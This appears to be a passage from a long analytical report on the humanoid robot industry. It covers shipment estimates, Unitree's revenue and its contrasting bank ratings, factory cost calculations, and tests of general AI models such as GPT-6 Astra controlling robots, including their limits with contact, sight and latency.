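Li Yifan expects robots to improve gradually and doubts that they will have a sudden ChatGPT moment. He compares the process to building muscle at a gym, where a coach can explain the exercise but you still have to train. Sharpa needed 10,000 hours of training for ice cream. Li hopes that similar jobs will take under 1,000 hours, burgers 100 and noodles 50, and says that progress at that rate would feel a little like a GPT moment. So far Sharpa has shown only the ice cream figure, so its second product will test his theory better than more ice cream would.

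## The view that sales and costs do not yet support a mass market

Companies have begun to earn money from robots at some workstations, but most humanoids still go to buyers who want to study them, train them or use them in performances. Sceptics about the business think these sales are weak evidence of demand for robot labour. They also think a humanoid usually costs more than the worker whose job it would do. They accept that sales are growing very quickly, and some expect a huge market in the 2030s.

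### Counting the robots

Market research firms give different estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to 凤凰网科技, while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000. Smart Analytics Global's estimate was about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The last column below contains figures calculated backwards from each firm's growth rate.

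| Firm | First half of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Implied first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 432% | about 4,700 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | nearly 300% | about 5,500 |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 272% | about 5,100 |

Most of the gap between the two lower counts comes from the two biggest companies, AgiBot and Unitree. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 robots and Unitree with more than 7,000, against 8,400 and 5,900 in the other count. Those differences account for about 2,400 of the total gap of about 2,900 robots. The research firms may disagree about which AgiBot models are humanoids or about when a robot has "shipped", or they may have different estimates. Part of the gap may also come from some firms including wheeled robots or small makers that others leave out. IDC's figures are odder still, because they are the highest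 for 2026 and the lowest for 2025.

The Chinese government's figure of more than 40,000 for the same six months counts robots produced. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, so if both figures used the same definition of a humanoid, at least 15,000 robots would have been built without reaching a customer. It is more likely that the government uses a broader definition, though some robots were probably in warehouses or in their makers' own training centres.

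All of these counts are a small fraction of the ten million robots a year that Wang considers necessary. CGTN (2026) reports that IDC put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 18,000 robots and revenue at about $440 million. That is roughly $24,000 per robot. In *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), IDC forecasts just over 510,000 robots for 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects about 500,000. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a real mass market within five years.

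However, forecasters have recently been too cautious. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted that 14,000 humanoids would ship in China that year. It then doubled the figure to 28,000 and, in June, raised it to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The bank more than tripled its forecast within six months, so it probably can't predict much about 2030, and neither can sceptics who extrapolate from today's sales.

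### Who buys them

The sceptics' case depends more on who is buying humanoids than on how many are sold. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to "data production & research". About 19% went to service work such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide.

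Data production means using robots to record movements that will train AI models. The robot industry is in effect one of its own best customers, because companies that hope to sell working robots later buy robots now to collect training data. Leju, for example, has placed its robots in several data and training centres. This demand could last for years if robots need 100 million hours of practice, as AgiBot's Yao Maoqing suggested. But it depends on investors continuing to pay for the training, which they will do only if they expect factories, shops and families to buy the trained robots.

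Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, whereas Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and warehouse robots add up to only about 37%. Both figures could be right if Smart Analytics Global counts roughly half of the remaining robots as commercial. A robot hired to dance at a shopping centre, for example, is doing a commercial job, but it isn't replacing a warehouse worker.

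Factories often put AI on machines other than humanoids. IDC estimates that Chinese industry spent about 5.74 billion yuan on robots with embodied AI in 2025, of which about 3.62 billion, or 63%, went on applications built around ordinary industrial robots. An arm fixed to the floor doesn't need power for legs and can't fall over. If GPT-7 or another model makes robots much better at handling objects, it will improve these arms too, so a breakthrough in AI wouldn't necessarily favour humanoids.

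### Unitree's sales and Wang's replies

Unitree does not fit the sceptics' view well because it makes money. Its revenue was nearly 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 and about 1.15 billion in the first half of 2026, up 48.5% on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). It made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the third quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Profitability Isn’t Absolute Criterion for Judging Robotic Firms, Unitree Founder Says* (2026).

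Humanoids brought in just over 51% of Unitree's 2025 revenue, overtaking robot dogs for the first time, according to the company's prospectus as cited in I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Unitree shipped about 5,500 humanoids that year, so its average revenue per humanoid was nearly 160,000 yuan.

Average revenue per humanoid seems to have fallen since. Unitree shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on either firm's count, but took in only about two-thirds as much revenue. If revenue from its robot dogs continued at the 2025 rate, the humanoids brought in about 735 million yuan, or 105,000 yuan each on Counterpoint's count and 125,000 on the lower one. This is a rough estimate, and the fall may be due to a shift towards smaller models. Cheaper robots are good for new buyers but may reduce what people who bought one a year ago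 can earn by reselling it or renting it out.

Counterpoint says Unitree is strongest in the research and education market. Wang defends his robots' performances as training for stability and a test of reliability. He has a point, because a robot that gets up after a kick will probably also survive a bump from a trolley. But a fight tests a robot against heavy blows for a few minutes, while factory work wears it out through hundreds of thousands of light, identical movements. Wang could claim more credit for the fact that performances pay for the production of thousands of robots and joint motors, which gives Unitree practice at making them cheaply.

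Wang told the WISE conference on 26 November that profit is important but isn't the only way to measure a robot company. He said Unitree would spend more on promising technology such as AI even if its profitability fell. The company's research spending had already risen by 191% in the third quarter, to 263 million yuan.

It doesn't really address the sceptics' concern, which is mostly about the customers' profits. A G1 that does no paid work can be good value for a university but not for a factory, and Unitree's accounts don't show whether factories would make money from its robots. Tian Lihui, a finance professor quoted by Xinhua, called profitability the ultimate test for the industry now that Unitree has listed. That test will be more informative when more of the revenue comes from businesses that put the robots to work.

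Wang concedes part of the argument. He said in the same speech that robots could start work before AI was fully mature, but that expanding production might still take a long time.

### Two banks and one forecast

JPMorgan was among the sceptics until Wang spoke in Hangzhou. The bank first rated Unitree "underweight", advising investors to hold less of the stock than usual, with a target price of 300 yuan. The shares closed at 436.63 yuan on 13 October. A columnist on TMTPost took the rating as a sign that nobody can value a company whose timetable depends on another company's AI models.

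After visiting the Shanghai industry fair, JPMorgan's analysts thought that Chinese robot makers had good hardware but hadn't turned it into steady, repeatable demand. Orders still came mainly from researchers, developers and small pilot projects.

On 25 October, three days after Wang's speech, JPMorgan raised its rating of Unitree by two levels to "overweight" and its price target to 995 yuan. It cited the shorter timeline Wang had forecast in the speech and concluded that rapid sales growth would begin sooner. It kept its forecast for Unitree's humanoid sales in 2026 at about 14,000 units but raised its forecast for 2028 from about 42,000 to about 112,000.

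The target depends almost entirely on that last number. JPMorgan values Unitree at 30 times its expected 2028 revenue of 13.38 billion yuan, which comes to about 400 billion. Unitree has roughly 404 million shares, so each would be worth about 993 yuan. If revenue fell in proportion to the old sales forecast, the same method would give

995 × 41,552 / 111,554 ≈ 371 yuan

which isn't far from the bank's original target. (The true figure would be somewhat higher, because Unitree also sells robot dogs.)

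JPMorgan attributed its upgrade to an earlier take-off for the whole industry, but its 2028 forecast mostly raises Unitree's share of a market of about the same size. The bank now expects Unitree to have 21% of the world market that year, up from 8%. Dividing its forecasts of Unitree's sales by these shares gives a world market of about 520,000 humanoids before the upgrade and about 530,000 after it. Wang's speech is a weaker reason to expect a larger share for Unitree than to expect an earlier take-off, because a better model from OpenAI would also be available to Unitree's competitors.

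JPMorgan based its upgrade mainly on Wang's own statements, so the upgrade isn't independent support for his dates. The bank also cited the scarcity of listed robot companies, which can keep a share price high regardless of how well the robots perform. It still listed things Unitree had yet to prove, including repeat orders, reliable handling of objects and safety. By 27 October the shares had risen more than 60% in less than two weeks, despite Unitree's own warning to investors, according to CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* (2026).

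金融界's *高盛首次覆盖宇树科技给予“卖出”评级，目标价347.1元* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs began covering Unitree in late November with a "sell" rating and a target price of 347.1 yuan. JPMorgan, which recommended buying the stock, had just raised its own target to 1,060 yuan. 每日经济新闻's *高盛喊卖出、摩根大通喊买入！ 宇树科技引发多空激辩 目标价相差713元* (2026) reports the 713-yuan gap between the two targets.

Goldman is optimistic about humanoids and expects worldwide shipments to grow from 75,000 in 2026 to 6.5 million in 2035, when the market would be worth $138 billion. That is still a third below Wang's ten million. The bank's doubts are about Unitree, which supplied 36% of the world's humanoids in 2025 but may not be as strong in factories as it is in laboratories. Goldman expects research and education to fall from 26% of shipments to 2% by 2035, and industrial work to rise from 26% to 39%.

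Goldman thinks the share price already reflects an expectation that Unitree will be among the top three makers in 2035, with more than 15% of world sales, and will keep an operating margin of at least 25% in the long run. By Goldman's forecast, 15% would be 975,000 robots that year. The shares still rose 19.9% on 27 November to 798.70 yuan, valuing the company at about 323 billion yuan, or around 190 times its 2025 revenue.

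### A year of robot work

Suppose a humanoid costs a factory 600,000 yuan a year (about $90,000), counting the machine itself, repairs and the people who look after it. It works two shifts a day at 80% of a person's speed, so it does the work of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 people. The cost of one worker's output is

600,000 / 1.6 = 375,000 yuan

If a Chinese factory worker costs the employer 100,000 yuan a year, including insurance, the robot costs almost four times as much. For the robot to break even, its total yearly cost would have to fall to 160,000 yuan (1.6 × 100,000).

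These are assumptions, and 600,000 yuan may be too high for an easy job. Kong Aixiang of the car-parts maker Zhaofeng expects his robots to pay for themselves in three to four years once they work twice as fast. A robot that costs 400,000 yuan and pays for itself in four years has to save 100,000 yuan a year after all other expenses. If it does the work of two people, those expenses can't exceed 100,000 yuan a year. That might cover electricity and spare parts, but it would leave little for engineers.

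Wages affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Where a worker costs $60,000 a year, or about 400,000 yuan, the same robot would break even at 640,000 yuan and would already be slightly cheaper than people, provided that local engineers cost no more than Chinese ones. Rich countries should therefore be the best market for Chinese humanoids. But TechRepublic reports that the United States now generally refuses to authorise new foreign-made advanced robots for import or sale, although models approved earlier are unaffected and conditional approvals are possible. More than 85% of demand in the first half of 2026 came from customers in China, where lower wages weaken the case for robots.

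### Wear, charging and safety

Wang has talked far more about AI than about how long a robot lasts. A robot that does one job every 30 seconds over two eight-hour shifts completes 1,920 jobs a day, or about 576,000 in a year of 300 working days. Its fingers close and open at least once for each job. Over time, the gears loosen, the cables crack from repeated bending, and the soft skin on the fingertips wears away. If a pair of hands cost 30,000 yuan, replacing it every two years would add 15,000 yuan a year to the running cost, while replacing it every month would add 360,000.

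Batteries are a smaller problem, and Unitree has made good progress on them. The H2 runs for about three hours on a charge. If it had to stop for an hour each time to recharge, it would work only 12 hours out of 16, and the cost of one worker's output would rise from 375,000 yuan to 500,000. Swapping batteries avoids most of the delay but requires spare packs and a person or machine to change them. The H2-X could work a full shift on one charge if it can in fact run for eight hours while lifting things. Two full charges a day would also age its batteries much more slowly than five or six.

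The cost of safety is harder to estimate. When a person steps too close to an ordinary industrial arm, the controller can stop it and lock the joints. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Even the small G1 weighs 35 kilograms. The risk of falling is one good reason several of the humanoids now working in factories have wheels. A fence would also solve the problem, but then the robot couldn't share a workspace with people, and sharing one is among the main reasons for giving it a human shape.

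Slower movement makes collisions less harmful but each job more expensive. Better AI should help, because a robot that reliably detects people can work quickly when nobody is near and slow down when somebody approaches.

China's industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoids in December 2025, and the committee published an overall system of standards in February 2026. In July it was still presenting research on its framework for safety standards, committee official Yin Chengxin told 杨 (2026). The framework is supposed to cover a robot's whole life, from development and training to maintenance and retirement. Until it exists in detail, each factory has to decide for itself what is safe enough, and families aren't equipped to make that judgment.

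Buyers also have to guess what a robot will be worth later. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with companies that rent out robots for performances, and AgiBot has its own rental service. Renting makes it cheaper to try a robot, but leaves the owner with the risk that it will lose value. A company that bought an H2 this year now competes with owners of the longer-running H2-X. If rents fall before the robot has paid for itself, the owner loses money even if the robot never breaks.

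### Tesla's date

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, was much more open about durability. On a call with investors on 21 October, the day before Wang's Hangzhou speech, he said Tesla would probably start delivering Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027. He said Tesla first had to improve the AI, the electromechanical design and the reliability, and make sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

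The hand is the main difficulty. Musk explained that the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin can't heal. A Tesla engineer added that the custom gears still raised reliability concerns. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla also told investors that parts of the design were still changing because the robots must be safe and durable.

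Tesla has started production in Fremont, California, on a line meant for a million robots a year. Musk thought it would take at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. Optimus has roughly 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits the whole line. In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 易 (2026) points out that Tesla published no figures for output, orders or sales, and adds that nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027. The Chinese broker Kaiyuan Securities thinks Tesla could make about 100,000 robots that year. Both forecasts could be right, since Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots just to practise tasks and collect data, and could use others in its own factories.

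Musk's dates for supplying Optimus to other companies have slipped before. In April 2024 he said deliveries would begin in 2025, according to Fortune (2024). He later hoped that higher production would make this possible in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By April 2026 he wanted Optimus to be useful outside Tesla "sometime next year", according to TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026).

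He is optimistic about humanoids and expects them to become the world's largest industry, which makes his remarks about hands more credible. Those remarks apply only partly to Unitree, which has sold simpler robots for years, mostly to customers who don't need them to handle parts for 16 hours a day. But Unitree will face the same wear if its robots start doing that kind of work. Musk's date also falls within Wang's range, and it is for the first deliveries to industrial customers, which would come well before a mass market.

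### Which costs better AI would cut

The AI progress Wang expects would help the 600,000-yuan robot a great deal, but it would affect only some of the robot's costs. The table divides the total into invented but plausible parts, in thousands of yuan a year. In the second column of figures, better AI lets the robot work at full human speed with far less supervision. In the third, the AI stays the same, but the robot, which costs 400,000 yuan, lasts five years instead of two and needs fewer repairs.

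| | Now | Better AI | Better hardware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the robot, spread over its life | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Repairs and spare parts | 120 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Engineers and supervision | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Computing and software | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Electricity and insurance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 600 | 450 | 400 | 250 |
| Workers' output | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
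| Cost of one worker's output | 375 | 225 | 250 | 125 |

Better AI alone cuts the cost by 40%, more than better hardware does, but the robot still costs over twice as much as a Chinese worker. Improving both brings its cost close to the worker's. If the robot could also work a third shift without wearing out faster, one worker's output would cost about 83,000 yuan, and a factory manager would have a good reason to buy it.

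A robot's costs depend partly on its AI. A robot that feels resistance and stops pushing will break fewer gears, so better AI should reduce repair costs somewhat. It may also help engineers design longer-lasting hands. But a more capable model may need more computing, and rapid progress can make a two-year-old robot hard to resell if the new software needs newer sensors or chips.

JPMorgan made a similar distinction even as it upgraded Unitree. Its analysts expect the difficulty to shift from reasoning to carrying out tasks in the real world. They listed sensors, motors, batteries, cooling, calibration, durability and repair service among the things robot makers will still have to get right.

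## Whether general AI models can handle physical contact in unfamiliar places

Better AI would make robot labour much cheaper, but only if it helps robots handle objects they have never touched. Wang and his critics disagree most about whether it will.

Wang expects that general models such as GPT-6 will soon control robots well enough, with little or no training on robots. 未尽研究 similarly argues in *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) that robot skill now grows out of the general abilities of large models. It reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's robotics director, said his team switched its software to GPT-6 Astra the day the model was released and overnight raised its scores on all its benchmarks to about 99%.

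The opposing view is that handling contact requires large amounts of data from real robots and a controller that reacts within milliseconds, and that a general model in a data centre has neither. According to 未尽研究, the majority view at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, was a middle position in which general models and robot-trained models would divide the work.

### Tests on real robots

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the painting was very good after five iterations.

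Outside groups soon tried tasks that left less room for error. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint research team connected the model to eight robots, from single arms to a Unitree G1. The team gave it no examples of the tasks, but people wrote instructions covering details such as joint limits and camera positions, and on some robots they told the model where to grip. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged each result. Most attempts had a one-hour time limit.

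Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one of the arms, and a mobile robot completed nine of 23 attempts at navigation and search. But it failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots. A robot with a true success rate of 24% would fail 11 times in a row about one time in twenty, so Astra may still be able to insert a plug occasionally, though it is clearly far worse at this than at picking up objects.

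The type of contact seems to explain much of this difference. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 household tasks by the contact they require. Astra tried each task three times without examples, using a two-armed robot with two-fingered grippers.

| Type of contact | Examples | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Placing an object or lining it up | Nesting cups, hanging a hat | 12 of 15 |
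| Controlling force with one steady grip | Wiping a whiteboard, pulling the cap off a marker | 10 of 21 |
| Controlling force while changing grip | Unscrewing a bottle cap, sweeping up scattered blocks | 0 of 12 |

Astra lined up a charger with a socket in all three attempts, but the task didn't include pushing it in. It succeeded every time with an orange and failed every time with a piece of jelly. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an earlier test with the same pattern, in which Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. These are evidently the 95% and 10% success rates that 韩工观察 quoted when criticising Wang's forecast.

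These results fit Wang's account of the last few millimetres very well, but they don't necessarily fit his dates. Astra might also do better on a more capable robot. The robot arms Yu and colleagues used had no force sensors, so Astra had to estimate from pictures and joint positions how hard it was pressing, which may have made jelly harder to handle.

### Two months of progress

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, did much better than GPT-6 Astra. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on a two-armed robot, which attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of the attempts in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts, chance can't explain a difference that large.

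Some of the gains were in contact tasks. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. 量子位 doesn't say how often the new model succeeded at either task. The robot had no sense of touch, so the model did all this by sight.

The closest thing to a public trial of Wang's household robot used a simulated Unitree G1. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of language models on ten household and light industrial jobs. Each model practised a job five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the job in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

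Scores varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored perfectly on playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The conveyor task shows that a general model can do some assembly, at least in a simulator, though a family would probably care more about the dishes and the laundry.

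Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. It rates models by their odds of outscoring π0, the best robot model in the index in October 2024. The leader's odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, and then the leader's odds on them rose 21-fold in three months. This jump is the best evidence for Wang's optimism, because he says precision is where robots fail.

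But the five-week figure comes from less than three months of data. Two releases eight days apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, added 281 points to the top rating. On Playground's scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so those eight days account for a fivefold increase:

10^(281/400) ≈ 5

General models also still perform poorly on the hardest tasks when run on real robots. On one leading benchmark, the best model fully completes one in ten tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the recent pace of improvement lasts another year, the best model will complete nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the older pace, it would complete about one in four. Wang's fast case for 2027 therefore depends on roughly the recent pace continuing.

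The rapid gains also raise doubts about how general these models still are. A model that controls a robot by writing code should get better at it as its coding improves, and until October most did. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. Playground believes the leading laboratories are now training their models specifically for robots, though its public data can't confirm this. If so, the model could come from OpenAI, as Wang predicts, and still need robot data, as his critics argue.

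Google's Gemini 4 improved less with robots than GPT-6 Astra did, although it improved more at coding. Between Gemini 4's Argon and Carbon versions, its average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but its robot rating rose by only 70 points, which multiplies its odds of success by about 1.5. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the robot rating rose by 317 points, which multiplies the odds by about six. A more capable general model isn't necessarily much better with robots, and this applies to GPT-7 too.

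### Models trained on robots

General models have overtaken robot-trained ones on average, but not at everything. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares them on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. Without any training on the tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of them, about three percentage points more than DM0.5, the highest-ranked public robot model. Astra's lead came from open-ended tasks and tasks that test generalization. DM0.5 was better at tasks that require precision, memory or long sequences.

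A second simulated contest, RoboColiseum, produced a similar split. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3% overall and GPT-6 Astra 76.0%, with Gemini 4 Argon last of the four general models tested. The general models were better than robot-trained ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to Paimon, a specialised robot model, at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. Gemini's strengths included sorting parcels and coping with disturbances.

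In one of these tests, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When somebody told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. So the model could make the movement but lacked the practical knowledge to use the handles. Such help is easy to give, but a household robot would have to manage without it or keep asking.

Robot-trained models vary a great deal too. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a version of π0.5, one of the best-known such models, completed only 6.9% of the tasks by itself after training on RoboDojo. The American company Physical Intelligence makes π0.5. Google DeepMind has combined the two approaches since early 2025 in its Gemini Robotics models, which use a general model's abilities both to reason about a scene and to control a robot. One version could transfer some skills from one robot to another without training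 on the second.

The most impressive demonstrations of robot-trained models are fast. At the Shanghai AI fair in July, the outlet 光锥智能 watched robots in a mock pharmacy take an order, fetch the medicine and put it on the counter in less than a minute. Three robots with different bodies, each from a different maker, shared one model, LingBot-VLA 2.0. Nearby, the A1 robot from 它石智航 plugged soft car wiring into holes with sub-millimetre accuracy, adjusting its grip as the wires bent. 光锥智能 gives no success rates, and many exhibitors had collected data on site beforehand. AgiBot's 99.9% success rate with locating pins at a car-parts factory also suggests that robots can do precise contact work when their makers prepare them for it.

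### Familiar and unfamiliar settings

Wang complains that robot models succeed nearly every time where they have trained and much less often elsewhere. General models have a milder version of the same weakness. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that in one set of simulated humanoid tasks, studying recorded demonstrations beforehand raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. The model's weights didn't change. Instead, it wrote itself notes and small programs and consulted them during the test.

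These notes were of limited use for new tasks. The team also gave Astra notes from four groups of RoboDojo tasks and tested it on a fifth group that had no demonstrations. That group had the lowest success rate of the five, even when the model had ten times the usual number of steps. Astra has an advantage over most robot models in unfamiliar settings because it can act sensibly without examples. But it does better with them, and nobody can record demonstrations in every home.

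*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) gives a good example of that advantage. On a real two-armed robot, Astra succeeded 90% of the time in a test of selecting the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5. The test mainly required the robot to recognise what to pick up, which one would expect a general model to do well.

Real homes are a harder test than any of these. Figure's robot tidied the living room in 40% of its attempts in unfamiliar homes, but Figure both trained the robot and ran the test. No outside group seems to have published a comparable trial of GPT-6.2 Astra in homes.

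### Errors of sight

A robot without a sense of touch has to judge contact by sight, and general models sometimes misread camera images. In a simulation where the task was to hang up a mug, Astra treated the handle overlapping the peg in its camera image as evidence that the mug was hanging. From that angle, a handle in front of a peg looks much like a handle around it, and the mug ended up on the table. Better planning doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because the robot wrongly judges that the task is complete.

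新智元 reports that camera noise and partly blocked lenses lowered the scores of all four general models on RoboColiseum, with GPT-6.1 Sol's scores falling the most. A robot in a steamy kitchen will often have similarly poor images.

Astra can sometimes move a camera to get a better view, though. In a flower-arranging task, the arm holding the stem blocked its own camera's view of the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the vase's opening, then put the flower in. On a one-armed robot, it never saw the opening and dropped the flower beside the vase. People who steer robots to record demonstrations rarely move a camera like this because they can see the scene themselves, so a model that only imitates them has little chance to learn to do it.

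### Ten seconds between decisions

In XDOF's tests, the average delay before each prediction fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra. A controller that issues 50 commands a second would make about 500 corrections in 10.1 seconds. 机器之心 reports that when somebody let Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds.

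Slow answers are just as bad for gripping. If a wet glass slides through a robot's fingers at one centimetre a second and the command to squeeze harder takes ten seconds to arrive, the glass has moved ten centimetres and probably fallen. The arm can't make small adjustments while it waits, so even the right command would come too late.

Simulations can hide this problem because the virtual world usually stops while the model thinks. With demonstrations to study and up to ten times the normal number of steps, Astra achieved a high score of 81.9% on RoboDojo, but each attempt took more than three hours on average. On a real Unitree G1, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to handle an object lasted over an hour. Long attempts also wear out the hardware. During repeated grasps, the finger joints of one robot hand stalled under load and reached 62°C, which interrupted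 the attempt.

The usual solution is to give the robot its own fast controller. The general model sets where the hand should go and how it should grip the glass, and the controller moves the hand, tightening the fingers as soon as the glass slips. When the movement ends, or the force exceeds a limit, the general model uses a new view of the scene to select the next step. This can take ten seconds, provided the robot is holding the glass securely.

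The joint research team tried a version of this on RoboDojo, with π0.5 as the faster model. The last column gives the number of tokens, the small units of text and images that AI companies charge for. The team estimates that a million tokens cost about a dollar.

| Arrangement | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 acts without review | 5.8% | 0.4 |
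| Astra reviews each movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Astra reviews four movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra reviews two at a time after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

A good planner evidently can't make up for a poor controller just by giving it goals. Success rose only when Astra checked π0.5's movements before the robot made them, and such checks bring back much of the delay. The controller has to be good enough to respond to a slipping glass without them.

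Galbot, a Chinese robot company, found in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that Astra and π0.5 together completed 48% of a selection of RoboDojo tasks. The pair used about 45% fewer tokens than Astra did when it controlled the robot directly. Galbot also had Astra directly control a robot hand to move objects within its grasp, but Astra had trouble coordinating the fingers.

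Humanoids need this division of work even more because they have to balance. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that general models couldn't yet control humanoids without a controller trained in advance, though newer models were improving quickly. Using the G1's existing walking controller, Astra turned, walked and stopped correctly in all three attempts. It also succeeded in two of three attempts to pick something up and drop it. That arrangement suits Unitree, which has spent years on motion control.

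Developers could also make the models faster. 天南 and 瓦力 (2026) argue in *王兴兴预言GPT-7将打穿具身，我们感受到焦虑在蔓延* that the delay can be solved, for example through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Robots can currently carry models with a few billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the largest general models have trillions. A small model would lose some of the general knowledge, but holding a glass may not require much of it.

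In XDOF's tests, the delay fell by a third in about two months. At that rate, it would take almost two years, until autumn 2028, to reach a tenth of a second. Two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast, but they suggest that fast local controllers will remain necessary throughout 2027.

### Three sources of data

天南 and 瓦力 consider contact the harder problem in the short term, and think more data can solve it. The industry gets its data from people, simulators and real robots.

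People are the cheapest source of training data. They can wear gloves or hold a gripper while they work, and the equipment records their movements, what they see and what they touch. 光锥智能 reports that AgiBot sells a light robot arm built to match its recording equipment, so that less is lost when a robot learns from the recordings. Xiang Shaoqing of Sharpa told the Shanghai panel in October that human recordings also contain knowledge of how the world and the body work, which suits robots with roughly human bodies. But the recordings don't include the effects of a robot's slack gears or miscalibrated camera, so a robot can't learn from them how to correct for these faults.

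Simulation provides almost unlimited practice and the exact position of every object. It is least accurate for friction and soft materials, though careful work can narrow the gap with reality. Yu and colleagues weighed and measured the real objects, then adjusted the simulated friction until things slid as they did on the real table. Astra then succeeded equally often in simulation and reality on ten of the 16 tasks, and the number of successes differed by one on each of the other six. With only three attempts per task, this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

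Data from real robots records their errors, including the difference between a command and the movement that follows, which is why Wang thinks it is crucial for the last few centimetres. He explained his view more fully in August, according to 网易智能's transcript. He wanted training to rely mainly on huge amounts of other data, including material from the internet, with some real-robot data added to match the model to the physical world. He called the other data more important but said robots needed both.

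So Wang thinks robots need data of their own, but he disagrees with Yao Maoqing of AgiBot about how much. Yao estimates 100 million hours. If people steered robots by hand at 50 yuan an hour, the wages would come to 5 billion yuan, or about $750 million. That is more than Unitree plans to spend on research from its share sale, though the largest AI companies could afford it. 天南 and 瓦力 similarly expect that most start-ups won't be able to afford to make robots intelligent, which favours Wang's idea of renting the robot's AI model from someone else.

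A smaller requirement would suit robot companies better. 胡 reports that Xiang wants customers to be able to collect a little data with Sharpa's tools, train the robot briefly and put it to work. That would be convenient for a restaurant chain, but it is more work than most families would do.

Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab wants factories to open their "drawers" of industrial data to robot companies. Such data could be valuable even if no robot produced it. A factory that records how tightly a machine turned each screw, and which products later failed, has measurements that distinguish good joints from bad ones. A robot could use these to check its work, which Astra does badly. They wouldn't teach the robot how a screw feels between its fingers, and manufacturers may reasonably worry that sharing their records will help competitors.

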